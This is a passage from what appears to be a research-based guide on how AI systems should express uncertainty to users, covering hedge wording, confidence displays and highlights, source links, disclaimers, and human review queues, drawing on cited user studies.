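Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, but a useful hedge should appear when the model's confidence in its answer is low. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, described in the introduction, come closer to testing hedges of this kind. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen letter for multiple-choice questions, and by P(True) for trivia questions. This let them calculate the same scores for the model's confidence and the readers' estimates.

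| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default text | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o version, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o version, discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

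The last column shows the results of the simulation that kept only the cases in which "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" happened to match the model's confidence. The matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in discrimination. In the GPT-4o version, readers were better calibrated than the model, which was somewhat underconfident.

The simulation probably slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" covered confidence up to 65% and "sure" began above 75%. But when they averaged over all possible cut-offs, readers' discrimination was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the default text. Another 81 participants read explanations that the model had rewritten to sound more or less sure, without the stock phrases, and the gains were similar. The best cut-offs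 differed between models, so a developer can't copy them from one system to another.

Longer explanations weakened the effect of the hedges. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine across the models. People trusted long explanations most and bare statements least, but discrimination was slightly lower for long explanations (0.54) than for bare statements (0.57). A developer who adds "I'm not sure" to an answer should therefore not follow it with a paragraph of supporting detail.

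### Why hedging every answer tells the reader nothing

A cautious developer could put "I may be wrong" on every answer. Suppose the recalibrated birthday system gives 100 dates, 60 at 80% confidence and 40 at 50%, so 68 are right.

| Where the hedge goes | Right among hedged dates | Right among unhedged dates |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 least certain | 50% | 80% |
| 40 chosen at random | about 68% | about 68% |
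| All 100 | 68% | none to compare |

Bayes' rule gives the general result:

odds of being right, given a hedge = overall odds × (share of right answers hedged / share of wrong answers hedged)

The system gets 68 dates right and 32 wrong, so the odds that a date is right are 68 to 32, or about 2.1. If it hedges only its 40 least certain dates, it hedges 20 of the 68 right ones (29%) and 20 of the 32 wrong ones (63%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of 0.47. Multiplying the overall odds by this ratio gives the odds that a hedged date is right, which are 1, or a probability of 50%. If the system hedges every date, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Hedging everything can still remind a new user that the system makes mistakes, but it doesn't help the user choose which dates to check.

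The random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were equally uninformative, yet people who saw them did better than people who saw none. This is probably because the system was right only half the time, but people who saw no hedges followed it 81% of the time. When a system is wrong that often, almost anything that makes people more sceptical will help.

| Share of questions people answered correctly | System right: no hedge → hedge | System wrong: no hedge → hedge |
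|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% → 89% | 44% → 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 33% → 48% |

A random first-person hedge lowers people's accuracy by 3 points when the system is right and raises it by about 8 points when the system is wrong, so it helps only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. The threshold for an impersonal hedge is about 57%. As a rough estimate, if a system were right 90% of the time, first-person hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal hedges by about 9. This assumes that people would react the same way to hedges from a more accurate system, which the experiment didn't test. But the estimate suggests that the study's gains don't justify hedging every answer from an accurate chatbot.

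### Saying why the answer is in doubt

"I'm not sure" gives no reason for the uncertainty, so readers supply their own. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found no information or conflicting information. A few thought it was protecting itself from blame or trying to seem more human, beliefs that give a reader little reason to check the answer.

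The wording affected which explanation people chose. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting or unreliable information, or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). This suggests using "I'm not sure" when the model's memory is weak and "It's not clear" when the sources disagree. Stating the reason would be better still.

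| Problem | Wording | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "I found no page that gives her birthday." | Ask the university or an archive |
| Conflicting information | "The staff page says 10 September, but an obituary says 3 July." | Compare the two sources |
| Outdated information | "The page listing her current post dates from 2023." | Look for a newer page |

There is little direct evidence that giving reasons for doubt helps. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of helping 18 people check long AI answers when they couldn't check everything. One showed confidence cues, while the other picked out doubtful passages, ranked them, explained the concern and suggested what to do about it. With the second, participants checked more efficiently, used their effort better and found the work less demanding. Because the second combined several kinds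 of help, the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

Their interviews with 12 other people show why readers may need this help. Participants had to find the doubtful passages themselves and often became suspicious of very specific details. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to doubt the whole text rather than particular points.

A model may invent its reason for being unsure, as GPT-3.5 did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. It had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. One short version of the explanation then named a wrong option as the correct answer.

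An application should give a reason for its uncertainty only if software can confirm that reason. If the system has searched the web, software can check that two pages give different dates, or that a page is three years old. If the model answered from memory, "I'm not sure" is safer than an explanation that nobody can verify.

### Other languages

Nearly all of the chatbot evidence above comes from people in the United States reading English. The IPCC research covers many more languages, and people in every sample tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. But *Lost in translation?*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from person to person.

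How models express confidence and how readers respond also differ by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou compared five languages. Models expressed uncertainty most often in Japanese and certainty most often in German and Mandarin. People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A Japanese hedge may therefore need to be stronger than its English translation to have the same effect.

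Translating a table of phrases word for word is therefore risky. The percentages can stay the same, but a developer should ask speakers of each language what probability they attach to each phrase. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes an easy way to collect candidate phrases. The method is to prompt a model for 50 sentences that express the same answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to reply, and then have people annotate them. A developer could do the same in each language and keep the phrases that readers agree on most.

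### A wording table

*CURE2026* (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026), the summary of a workshop on communicating uncertainty, reports that there is still no consensus on guidelines. The table below gives designers a starting point for English answers, based on the evidence above. It assumes that the developer has already recalibrated the confidence figures and that the rule for when to answer allows the system to reply.

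| Confidence | Wording | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | "Her birthday is 10 September." | Leaving these answers unhedged lets the other hedges stand out. "I'm completely sure" would add trust that the reader doesn't need. |
| 80% to 94% | "It's very likely 10 September (about 90%)." | Readers tend to take "very likely" alone to mean about 70%. "Most likely" is worse, because it can also describe the leading candidate at 40%. |
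| 60% to 79% | "It's probably 10 September (about 70%)." | The number settles what "probably" means. "Fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may get different reactions from readers. |
| 40% to 59% | "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 10 September (about 50%)." | The date may well be wrong, so the wording should prompt a check. "Maybe" might lead readers to ignore the answer altogether. |
| Below 40% | "I don't know the exact date, but it's very likely in the second half of the year (about 90%)." | The system switches to a less precise claim, with its own measured confidence. |
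| Below 40%, with no useful broader claim | "I don't know her birthday." | Readers could copy a specific date even if it came with a strong warning. |

The bands don't overlap, unlike the IPCC's, where a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The system should use the same phrase for the same band every time, even if this sounds repetitive, so that readers can learn what each phrase means. Rounding to the nearest ten avoids suggesting more precision than a few hundred test answers can support.

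Each hedge comes before the date in the same sentence, so it clearly applies to that claim. Application software can insert the phrases from a template, or a developer can train the model to use them. In the second case, a test of faithful expression can show whether the model uses them correctly.

An organisation should adjust the bands according to how serious an error would be for its users. An engraver, for example, might want the AI to hedge every answer in which its confidence is below 99%.

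### What careful wording can't fix

The table only translates the system's confidence into words. An "honest mistake" still reaches the reader as a plain statement, and the percentages can become inaccurate when users' questions change.

Readers may also notice a hedge and still follow a wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw a wrong answer with a first-person hedge got the question right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who answered the same questions without the system. Others will skip the hedge or drop it when they use the answer. For example, a library catalogue may have a single field for the date of birth, with no room for "probably", so a librarian who enters "10 September" records the date without the hedge.

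## Showing confidence, sources and warnings on the screen

If a catalogue field has no room for "probably", the interface could show a coloured mark beside the date, or a link to the page the date came from. The librarian can then copy "10 September" and still see that it needs checking. The designer has to decide how much text each mark covers, what it looks like, when it appears and whether to include a source.

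The leading chatbots mostly use links and a general warning. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) describes citations and links as a common design in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the major platforms also warn users that their systems can make mistakes. In 2023, Google tried a button in Bard, since renamed Gemini, that compared the answer's statements with Google Search results. It marked a statement green if the search found similar text, and orange if it found conflicting text or nothing relevant.

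### One score or marks on the parts

Suppose a chatbot writes a biography containing ten claims, and it is 99% confident in nine of them but only 50% confident in the birthday. Its average confidence is 94%, but the chance that the whole page is right is only about 46%, assuming the errors are independent (0.99⁹ × 0.5). Printing either figure at the top of the page as the "confidence" would not show readers that the birthday needs checking, but marking the birthday itself would.

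Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether such detail improves people's decisions. Their 192 participants lived in the United States and did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

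The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar showing a single score for the whole answer. The "reasoning steps" group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer's central claim, each with a percentage. The "single words" group saw words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. This group could also move a slider to hide the lighter shading.

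| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI (%) | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| One score | 65.7 | 76.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 |
| Marks on reasoning steps | 66.9 | 82.0 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
| Marks on single words | 73.0 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

Word-level marks significantly increased agreement with the AI, but by about six points whether it was right or wrong, so participants' accuracy did not improve. The other displays did not significantly improve accuracy either. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, the same increases in agreement would raise people's accuracy by about five points, but only because people would accept more of its answers overall, without getting better at spotting errors.

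Marks on the reasoning steps led people to check less. Participants who saw them opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. This is worrying because the percentages in the diagram came from the model whose answer was in doubt. Although they checked less, these participants were also less sure of their own answers than the group without marks.

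The experiment doesn't fully separate the level of detail from other differences between the displays. The shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence. Only the diagram gave reasons. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and that using one form for all three would be unrealistic. That is a fair defence if the aim is to compare displays as products might offer them. But the experiment didn't test colouring whole claims, so a designer who plans to do that can't assume that readers will stop opening links.

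### When highlighting helps

Highlights are more useful if they point to likely errors than if they point to improbable tokens. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested both kinds of highlight with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had ten minutes per program to correct three short Python programs that Codex, an OpenAI model, had written with errors. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the least probable tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers had identified those tokens by recording what nine other programmers edited when they corrected the same code.

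| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed (%) | 38.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged (%) | none highlighted | 73.9 | 35.3 |

The programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed look large but were not statistically significant. In one example, the probability-based highlight marked a function name, which was improbable only because many other names would have worked. The edit-based highlight marked a 1 that should have been −1.

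The edit-based result is close to a best case because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a predictor on records of what programmers change in similar situations.

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that show how well an answer agrees with a source, in two experiments with 208 participants in total. In the first, 104 IBM employees read an answer about the films Beyoncé had starred in, next to a source text that they could treat as true. The researchers had written the answer, about half of which was wrong, and scored each part by hand for agreement with the source. Participants then rated six ways of showing the scores.

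Participants liked it best when every phrase was coloured on a scale from red to green, and found the answer easier to check this way than as plain text. Surprisingly, they also trusted the system more, even though the wording was the same and half of it was still wrong. Perhaps they trusted it more because it marked its errors. In the group's earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), trust fell among people who had at first overestimated the answer's accuracy, which is more useful than a general rise in trust. The scores were also made by hand, so participants did not see the mistakes that real scoring software would make.

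Highlights can also mark support for an answer instead of doubt about it. In Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues' *HoT* (2025), a model highlights facts in its answer and the matching facts in the question. These highlights helped people short of time recognise right answers more accurately and quickly, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. A model can copy every fact correctly from the question and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a reader who checks only the highlighted facts may not notice.

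Warren and colleagues cite another mixed result, from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025). Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. *Believing without Seeing* reports a clearer success with scores that rate the quality of a model's explanations of images. The scores improved participants' accuracy by 11.1% when they judged the model's answers without seeing the images. The scores tracked correctness better than existing measures did, and participants had little other information to judge by.

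The marks reflected very different information, which explains some of the apparent conflict between these results. Marks based on token probabilities did not improve accuracy in either the coding study or the medical one. Marks based on records of real edits or handmade factuality scores were more reliable guides.

The tasks also differed. Participants could compare the Beyoncé answer with a text on the same screen, and programmers could run tests. People answering the medical questions had to find evidence and understand it, and one who reported checking carefully still got only half of the questions right. The studies also measured different outcomes. Do and colleagues asked people what they thought of the displays, while Villavicencio and colleagues counted correct decisions. These measures can give different results because people can like a display that doesn't help them.

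### Number, label, bar or colour

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with figures such as 85%. Some read the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several participants switched between meanings during a single interview.

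For the ten-claim biography, the right figure is 94% under some of these readings and 46% under others, so the designer has to say which reading is meant. A line such as "In our tests, about 85 of every 100 answers with this mark were right" would at least keep users from believing that someone has checked this particular answer. The studies here didn't test that wording, and the developer would need the test results to support it.

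The experiment that followed the interviews gives little reason to choose percentages over labels such as "high confidence", although most of the interviewees preferred percentages. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most screenshots included a confidence indicator, source icons or both. The percentage version showed high confidence as 85% and low confidence as 30%.

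| | Perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer actually right | 3.77 |
| Answer actually wrong | 3.62 |

Among participants who saw some form of confidence indicator, switching it from high to low changed their judgement by 0.15 points, about as little as switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Initial trust was slightly higher with a label than with a percentage. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust.

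Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong, and by more if the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers prefer cautious indicators. Caution may protect a chatbot's reputation, but displaying 60% confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time encourages people to rely on it too little. Recalibrating the figure avoids both problems for questions like those in the test set.

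Participants saw only one static screenshot and had no decision to make, which may explain some of the small effects. Daily users of a chatbot could learn what its labels mean, or learn to ignore them. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chatbot and so has a commercial interest in how such features perform.

The right form probably depends on how many marks the reader has to take in, since one number is easy to read but a page full of them is not. Warren's interviewees judged one figure for each answer. The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues saw marks throughout the code, and strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which could distract them. Do and colleagues likewise found that people preferred coloured phrases to a number on every phrase.

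Colours and bars need a clear direction. In the medical study, a longer red bar meant more uncertainty, while in the study by Warren and colleagues, a higher percentage meant more confidence. Someone moving between the two products could easily read "30%" as confidence when it meant uncertainty, or the reverse. A red-to-green scale also doesn't work for some colour-blind readers, so Do and colleagues recommend different end colours or added shading.

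Designers can show uncertainty with more than colours and bars. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues (2025) proposed and evaluated eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in summaries. They also built four prototypes around a language-analysis scenario in which three virtual agents help an analyst validate the text. They describe the project as exploratory, and it is more useful as a source of designs to test than as proof that any of them improves decisions.

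### Always visible, on request or hidden

A confidence figure that appears only on request would probably reach few of the people who need it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and nearly 95% said they checked its answers at least some of the time. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common methods.

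An interface can hide the reasons for a warning until the reader wants them. In U-Lens, the tool from the previous section that ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer, explanations and suggestions appear on a card only when the reader clicks a highlighted passage. The comparison version used the same underlying estimates but showed only "low", "medium" or "high" support for each sentence.

The 18 participants could check only five items in each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

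| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on items without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were significant, but the third was not. Mei and colleagues therefore showed that people made better choices about what to check, but not that they judged the evidence better once they had found it. Thirteen participants said the tool drew their attention to details they would have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. The participants were all aged 18 to 26. The tool depended on measurements from inside an open model, so a developer with only API access couldn't copy it exactly.

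Eight of the 18 participants complained about too much information or overlapping explanations. Six worried that the marks broke up their reading or distracted from the rest of the text, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. This is a general problem with marking only the doubtful parts, because readers may assume that an unmarked fact, such as a birthday, has been checked when the software may never have assessed it.

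For example, in one program in the coding study, someone who changed only the highlighted tokens could pass all the supplied tests but still leave an error in a rare case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights made this mistake. It was about as common among people without those highlights, but people who had them submitted the faulty code sooner. Colouring every phrase, as Do and colleagues recommend, at least lets readers tell text that scored well from text that has no score.

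A designer could also have the application remove the doubtful parts of an answer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports an experiment with 148 people in which removing the less factual content, or making it vaguer, led to higher trust than highlighting content did. People thought the answers were just as good. If the application removes only false claims, readers are better off and the trust is deserved. But if it removes a true claim by mistake, such as a birthday, readers can't know that there was anything to look up. An application that removes claims should say so and offer to show them.

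### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source gives the reader evidence from outside the model, which a confidence score can't provide. It can expose an "honest mistake" that no confidence signal detected. But the reader has to open the link, and the page has to support the claim.

How often people open links depends heavily on the setting. In the medical study, participants who saw no uncertainty marks opened links on more than half of the questions. The questions were hard, and the links and search panel were in plain view. The rate can be much lower in everyday searches. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Some of them surely had no reason to check, but designers still can't count on readers to open links and catch errors they don't suspect.

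Links also make an answer look better researched. One of Warren's interviewees said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In the screenshot experiment, source icons earned the second-highest initial trust of all the designs, although nobody could click them. An application that shows links therefore needs to make sure they deserve that trust.

Often they haven't. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked the citations of four AI search engines by hand. Only 51.5% of the sentences had full support from their citations, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those systems are old, and current products may do better. Still, a link can fail in several ways:

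- The page doesn't exist. Software can detect this before the answer appears.
- The page exists but doesn't give the birthday. Software can search the text for the date, though a match doesn't prove that the date belongs to the right person.
- The page gives the wrong birthday. Only a better source can reveal this.

Readers can check a link faster if it shows the sentence that contains the date. Warren's interviewees wanted excerpts for this reason, and they preferred panels that open within the conversation to pop-up windows. Warren and colleagues also cite fact-checking research in which people engaged more with evidence when the interface integrated it this way.

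Sources can reduce overreliance, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers if the system also gave sources, or if the explanation contradicted itself. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the study, people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the system, but some overreliance remained.

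The finding about contradictions suggests a simple warning. If repeated sampling gives a scientist's birthday as 10 September six times and 3 July three times, the application could show both dates instead of turning the disagreement into a percentage. A reader who sees both knows that at least one is wrong and what to look for on the scientist's staff page. The experiment tested contradictions within an explanation, not alternative answers side by side, so designers should test this display before relying on it.

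### Notices that never change

A notice that the system "can make mistakes" applies to every answer and is very easy to display. Like a hedge on every answer, it can't help readers tell which answers are wrong, but it may change how much they trust the system in general.

Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which general disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. However, a disclaimer may have more effect when someone first reads it in an experiment than after they have seen it in small print under many answers. These studies don't measure how many regular users still notice such disclaimers.

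Knowing that AI makes mistakes is also not enough to keep people from accepting wrong answers. Many participants in the medical study said they already knew this from experience, including people who saw no uncertainty marks. The group without marks still agreed with wrong answers 51.7% of the time. Nothing in the display showed them which four of the eight answers to distrust.

A notice is more informative if it appears only under certain conditions. For example, an application can show "No source found for this date" beside a birthday that the model gave from memory, but not beside one from a staff page. The application only needs to record whether it searched and what it found, so it doesn't need a confidence estimate. An organisation may still want a general notice for new users or for legal reasons, but it shouldn't count that notice as a check on any particular answer.

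### Choosing a display

The table gives a starting point for different kinds of answer. It combines results from different tasks, so a designer should still test the complete display with the people who will use it.

| What the user receives | What to show | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One short fact | One label or rounded percentage, with a line explaining what it measures | A bar that doesn't say whether longer means more or less certain |
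| A page with many claims | Colour on whole phrases or claims, the most doubtful first in a list, and reasons on request | A single score for the page, or shading based only on word probabilities |
| An answer from web pages | The supporting sentence beside each claim, with a link to the page | Links that software hasn't checked |
| An answer on which samples or sources disagree | The competing answers, with the source of each where there is one | An average that hides the disagreement |
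| Code or other work that the user can test | Marks on likely faults, with the tests close at hand | Any suggestion that unmarked code is safe |
| An answer with no reliable confidence estimate | A source if there is one, or a note that there is none | Marks that look like a measurement |

The last row may be the hardest to follow, because a coloured answer looks more trustworthy than a plain one. But a poor signal can cause harm that showing no signal would avoid. If software colours a false birthday green, the colour suggests that the reader doesn't need to check it. Do and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the answer by hand, but a working product has to rely on software. An "honest mistake" will look certain under any colour scheme, and its source link may lead to the page that caused the error.

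Even a perfect mark only shows readers where to look, and some lack the time or knowledge to check. One of Warren's interviewees said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush, because it meant extra work. Some participants in the medical study searched carefully and still chose the wrong answer. An editor can check a birthday in a minute by comparing two dates, but a patient checking the dose of a blood-pressure drug may open the right page and still not know which figure applies.

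## Sending uncertain answers to human reviewers

In human review, someone other than the person who asked approves, corrects or blocks an answer before anyone uses it. This differs from the work of raters, who compare answers to help train the model. A hospital, for example, could have a pharmacist check a chatbot's answer about a dose, because the pharmacist would know which dose applies to the patient. A reviewer with knowledge from outside the model can catch an "honest mistake", but only if the answer reaches the reviewer and the reviewer notices the error.

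### From a cut-off to a queue

Few organisations can check every answer, so software usually sends reviewers only those below a confidence cut-off. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, sets the cut-off from the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a review. It treats every reviewed error as caught. If reviewers miss some, a review is worth its cost when

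(1 − *p*) × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a review

where *p* is the confidence in the answer. Suppose a wrong catalogue entry costs £50 to put right and a review costs £2. With perfect reviewers, the library should review every answer with a confidence below 96%. If they catch 80% of errors, the cut-off falls to 95%.

A developer with too few marked answers has to set the cut-off cautiously, which sends more answers to review. In a simulation in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), doubtful cases went to a stronger model instead of a person. A cut-off set with 96 marked examples sent a median of 32% of cases to the stronger model, compared with 13% for one set with 384.

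Often more answers fall below the cut-off than the staff can check, so the order of the queue determines which errors they see. In the following invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the staff have time to review 200. They correct 80% of the errors in the answers they review.

| How the software picks 200 answers | Errors in the queue | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Of those, never reviewed |
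|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 16 | 84 | 80 |
| Lowest confidence first | 60 | 48 | 52 | 40 |
| Perfect selection | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Sorting by confidence triples the number of errors caught without extra staff time. But it is slightly optimistic to assume that the queue contains 60 of the 100 errors. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) studied software that judges whether a text is favourable to a named person or organisation. The least confident 10% of answers contained 31% of the errors, and the least confident 50% contained 83%. The first tenth had about three times its share of errors, and each further tenth added fewer.

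The gain can also be smaller when confidence is a poor guide to mistakes. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model read patients' drug histories to identify where each course of treatment began and ended, and clinicians reviewed some of its results. Reviewing the least confident cases first left 77.7% of the results correct, compared with 70.1% for random review. The model's confidence mostly reflected the length of a patient's history, which was a poor predictor of mistakes. Choosing cases with the researchers' own method required 28% less review than choosing them by the model's confidence.

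Confidence also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for sorting answers by review value, which depends on the chance of an error, its impact, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and the cost of the review. Suppose a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a wrong birthday. A dose with a 10% chance of being wrong should then be reviewed before a birthday with a 50% chance, but sorting by confidence would put the birthday first. When reviewers could check 20% of answers on the paper's benchmark, the two methods exposed users to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but sorting by review value resulted in less harm. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

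### What the reviewer gets, and where the corrections go

A reviewer who sees only a question and a fluent answer has little basis for judging whether the answer is correct. The queue could also show the doubtful claim, any conflicting answers the model gave when sampled repeatedly, and the page or record that would settle whether the claim is true.

Reviewers also need a way to say that they couldn't confirm an answer. If the only buttons are "approve" and "correct", a librarian who finds no birth record has to approve the date or make up another. Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. The queue in the invented example contains 140 right answers, and if reviewers wrongly changed 5% of them, they would add seven errors to the 52 that got through. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, where the reviewer was a second model, the methods that corrected the most errors also made many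 more right answers wrong.

The library can use the corrections to fix the catalogue entry or web page that misled the model, and the developer can use them to recalibrate the model's confidence. But they come almost entirely from low-confidence answers, so they can't show how reliable the high-confidence ones are. The organisation should therefore spend some of its reviews on a random sample of the answers outside the queue. In the example, 40 of the 800 unreviewed answers are wrong, or 5%. If the library spent 20 reviews per batch on this, it would have 200 random checks after ten batches. These would include about ten wrong answers, and reviewers would catch about eight, which is too few to reduce the number of errors much but enough to estimate it fairly well.

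### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% in the example is optimistic for some kinds of review. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained an error, such as a false statement or a potentially harmful omission.

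According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty AI drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

If reviewers caught only 30% of the errors in the example's low-confidence queue, they would stop 18 instead of 48, hardly more than the 16 that careful reviewers would catch in a random queue. An organisation can therefore lose nearly all the benefit of good selection if its reviewers skim. The simulation was small, however, and the physicians had no sign of which drafts were doubtful. Reviewers who know that 30% of their queue is wrong may well read more carefully.

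Human reviewers did much better at catching errors in other studies. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked on it removed the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

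One likely reason for the difference is that these reviewers could compare the draft with something they already knew or had on record. A physician who remembers what she dictated, or can see that nobody applied a splint, doesn't need to research the answer, while a reviewer of a general chatbot often does. *For the record* notes that omissions are harder to catch, even for someone who was in the room, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

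### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's suggestion without checking it independently. Researchers described it long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced the bias to how people divide their attention. The review drew on work in aviation, medicine and the military. If it is right, experts can be as prone to the bias as novices when the machine is usually right and they have other work to do.

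*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

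Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three faulty cases, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first is open to the same influence, although these physicians were making their own diagnoses rather than approving answers for someone else.

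In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then judged it again with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

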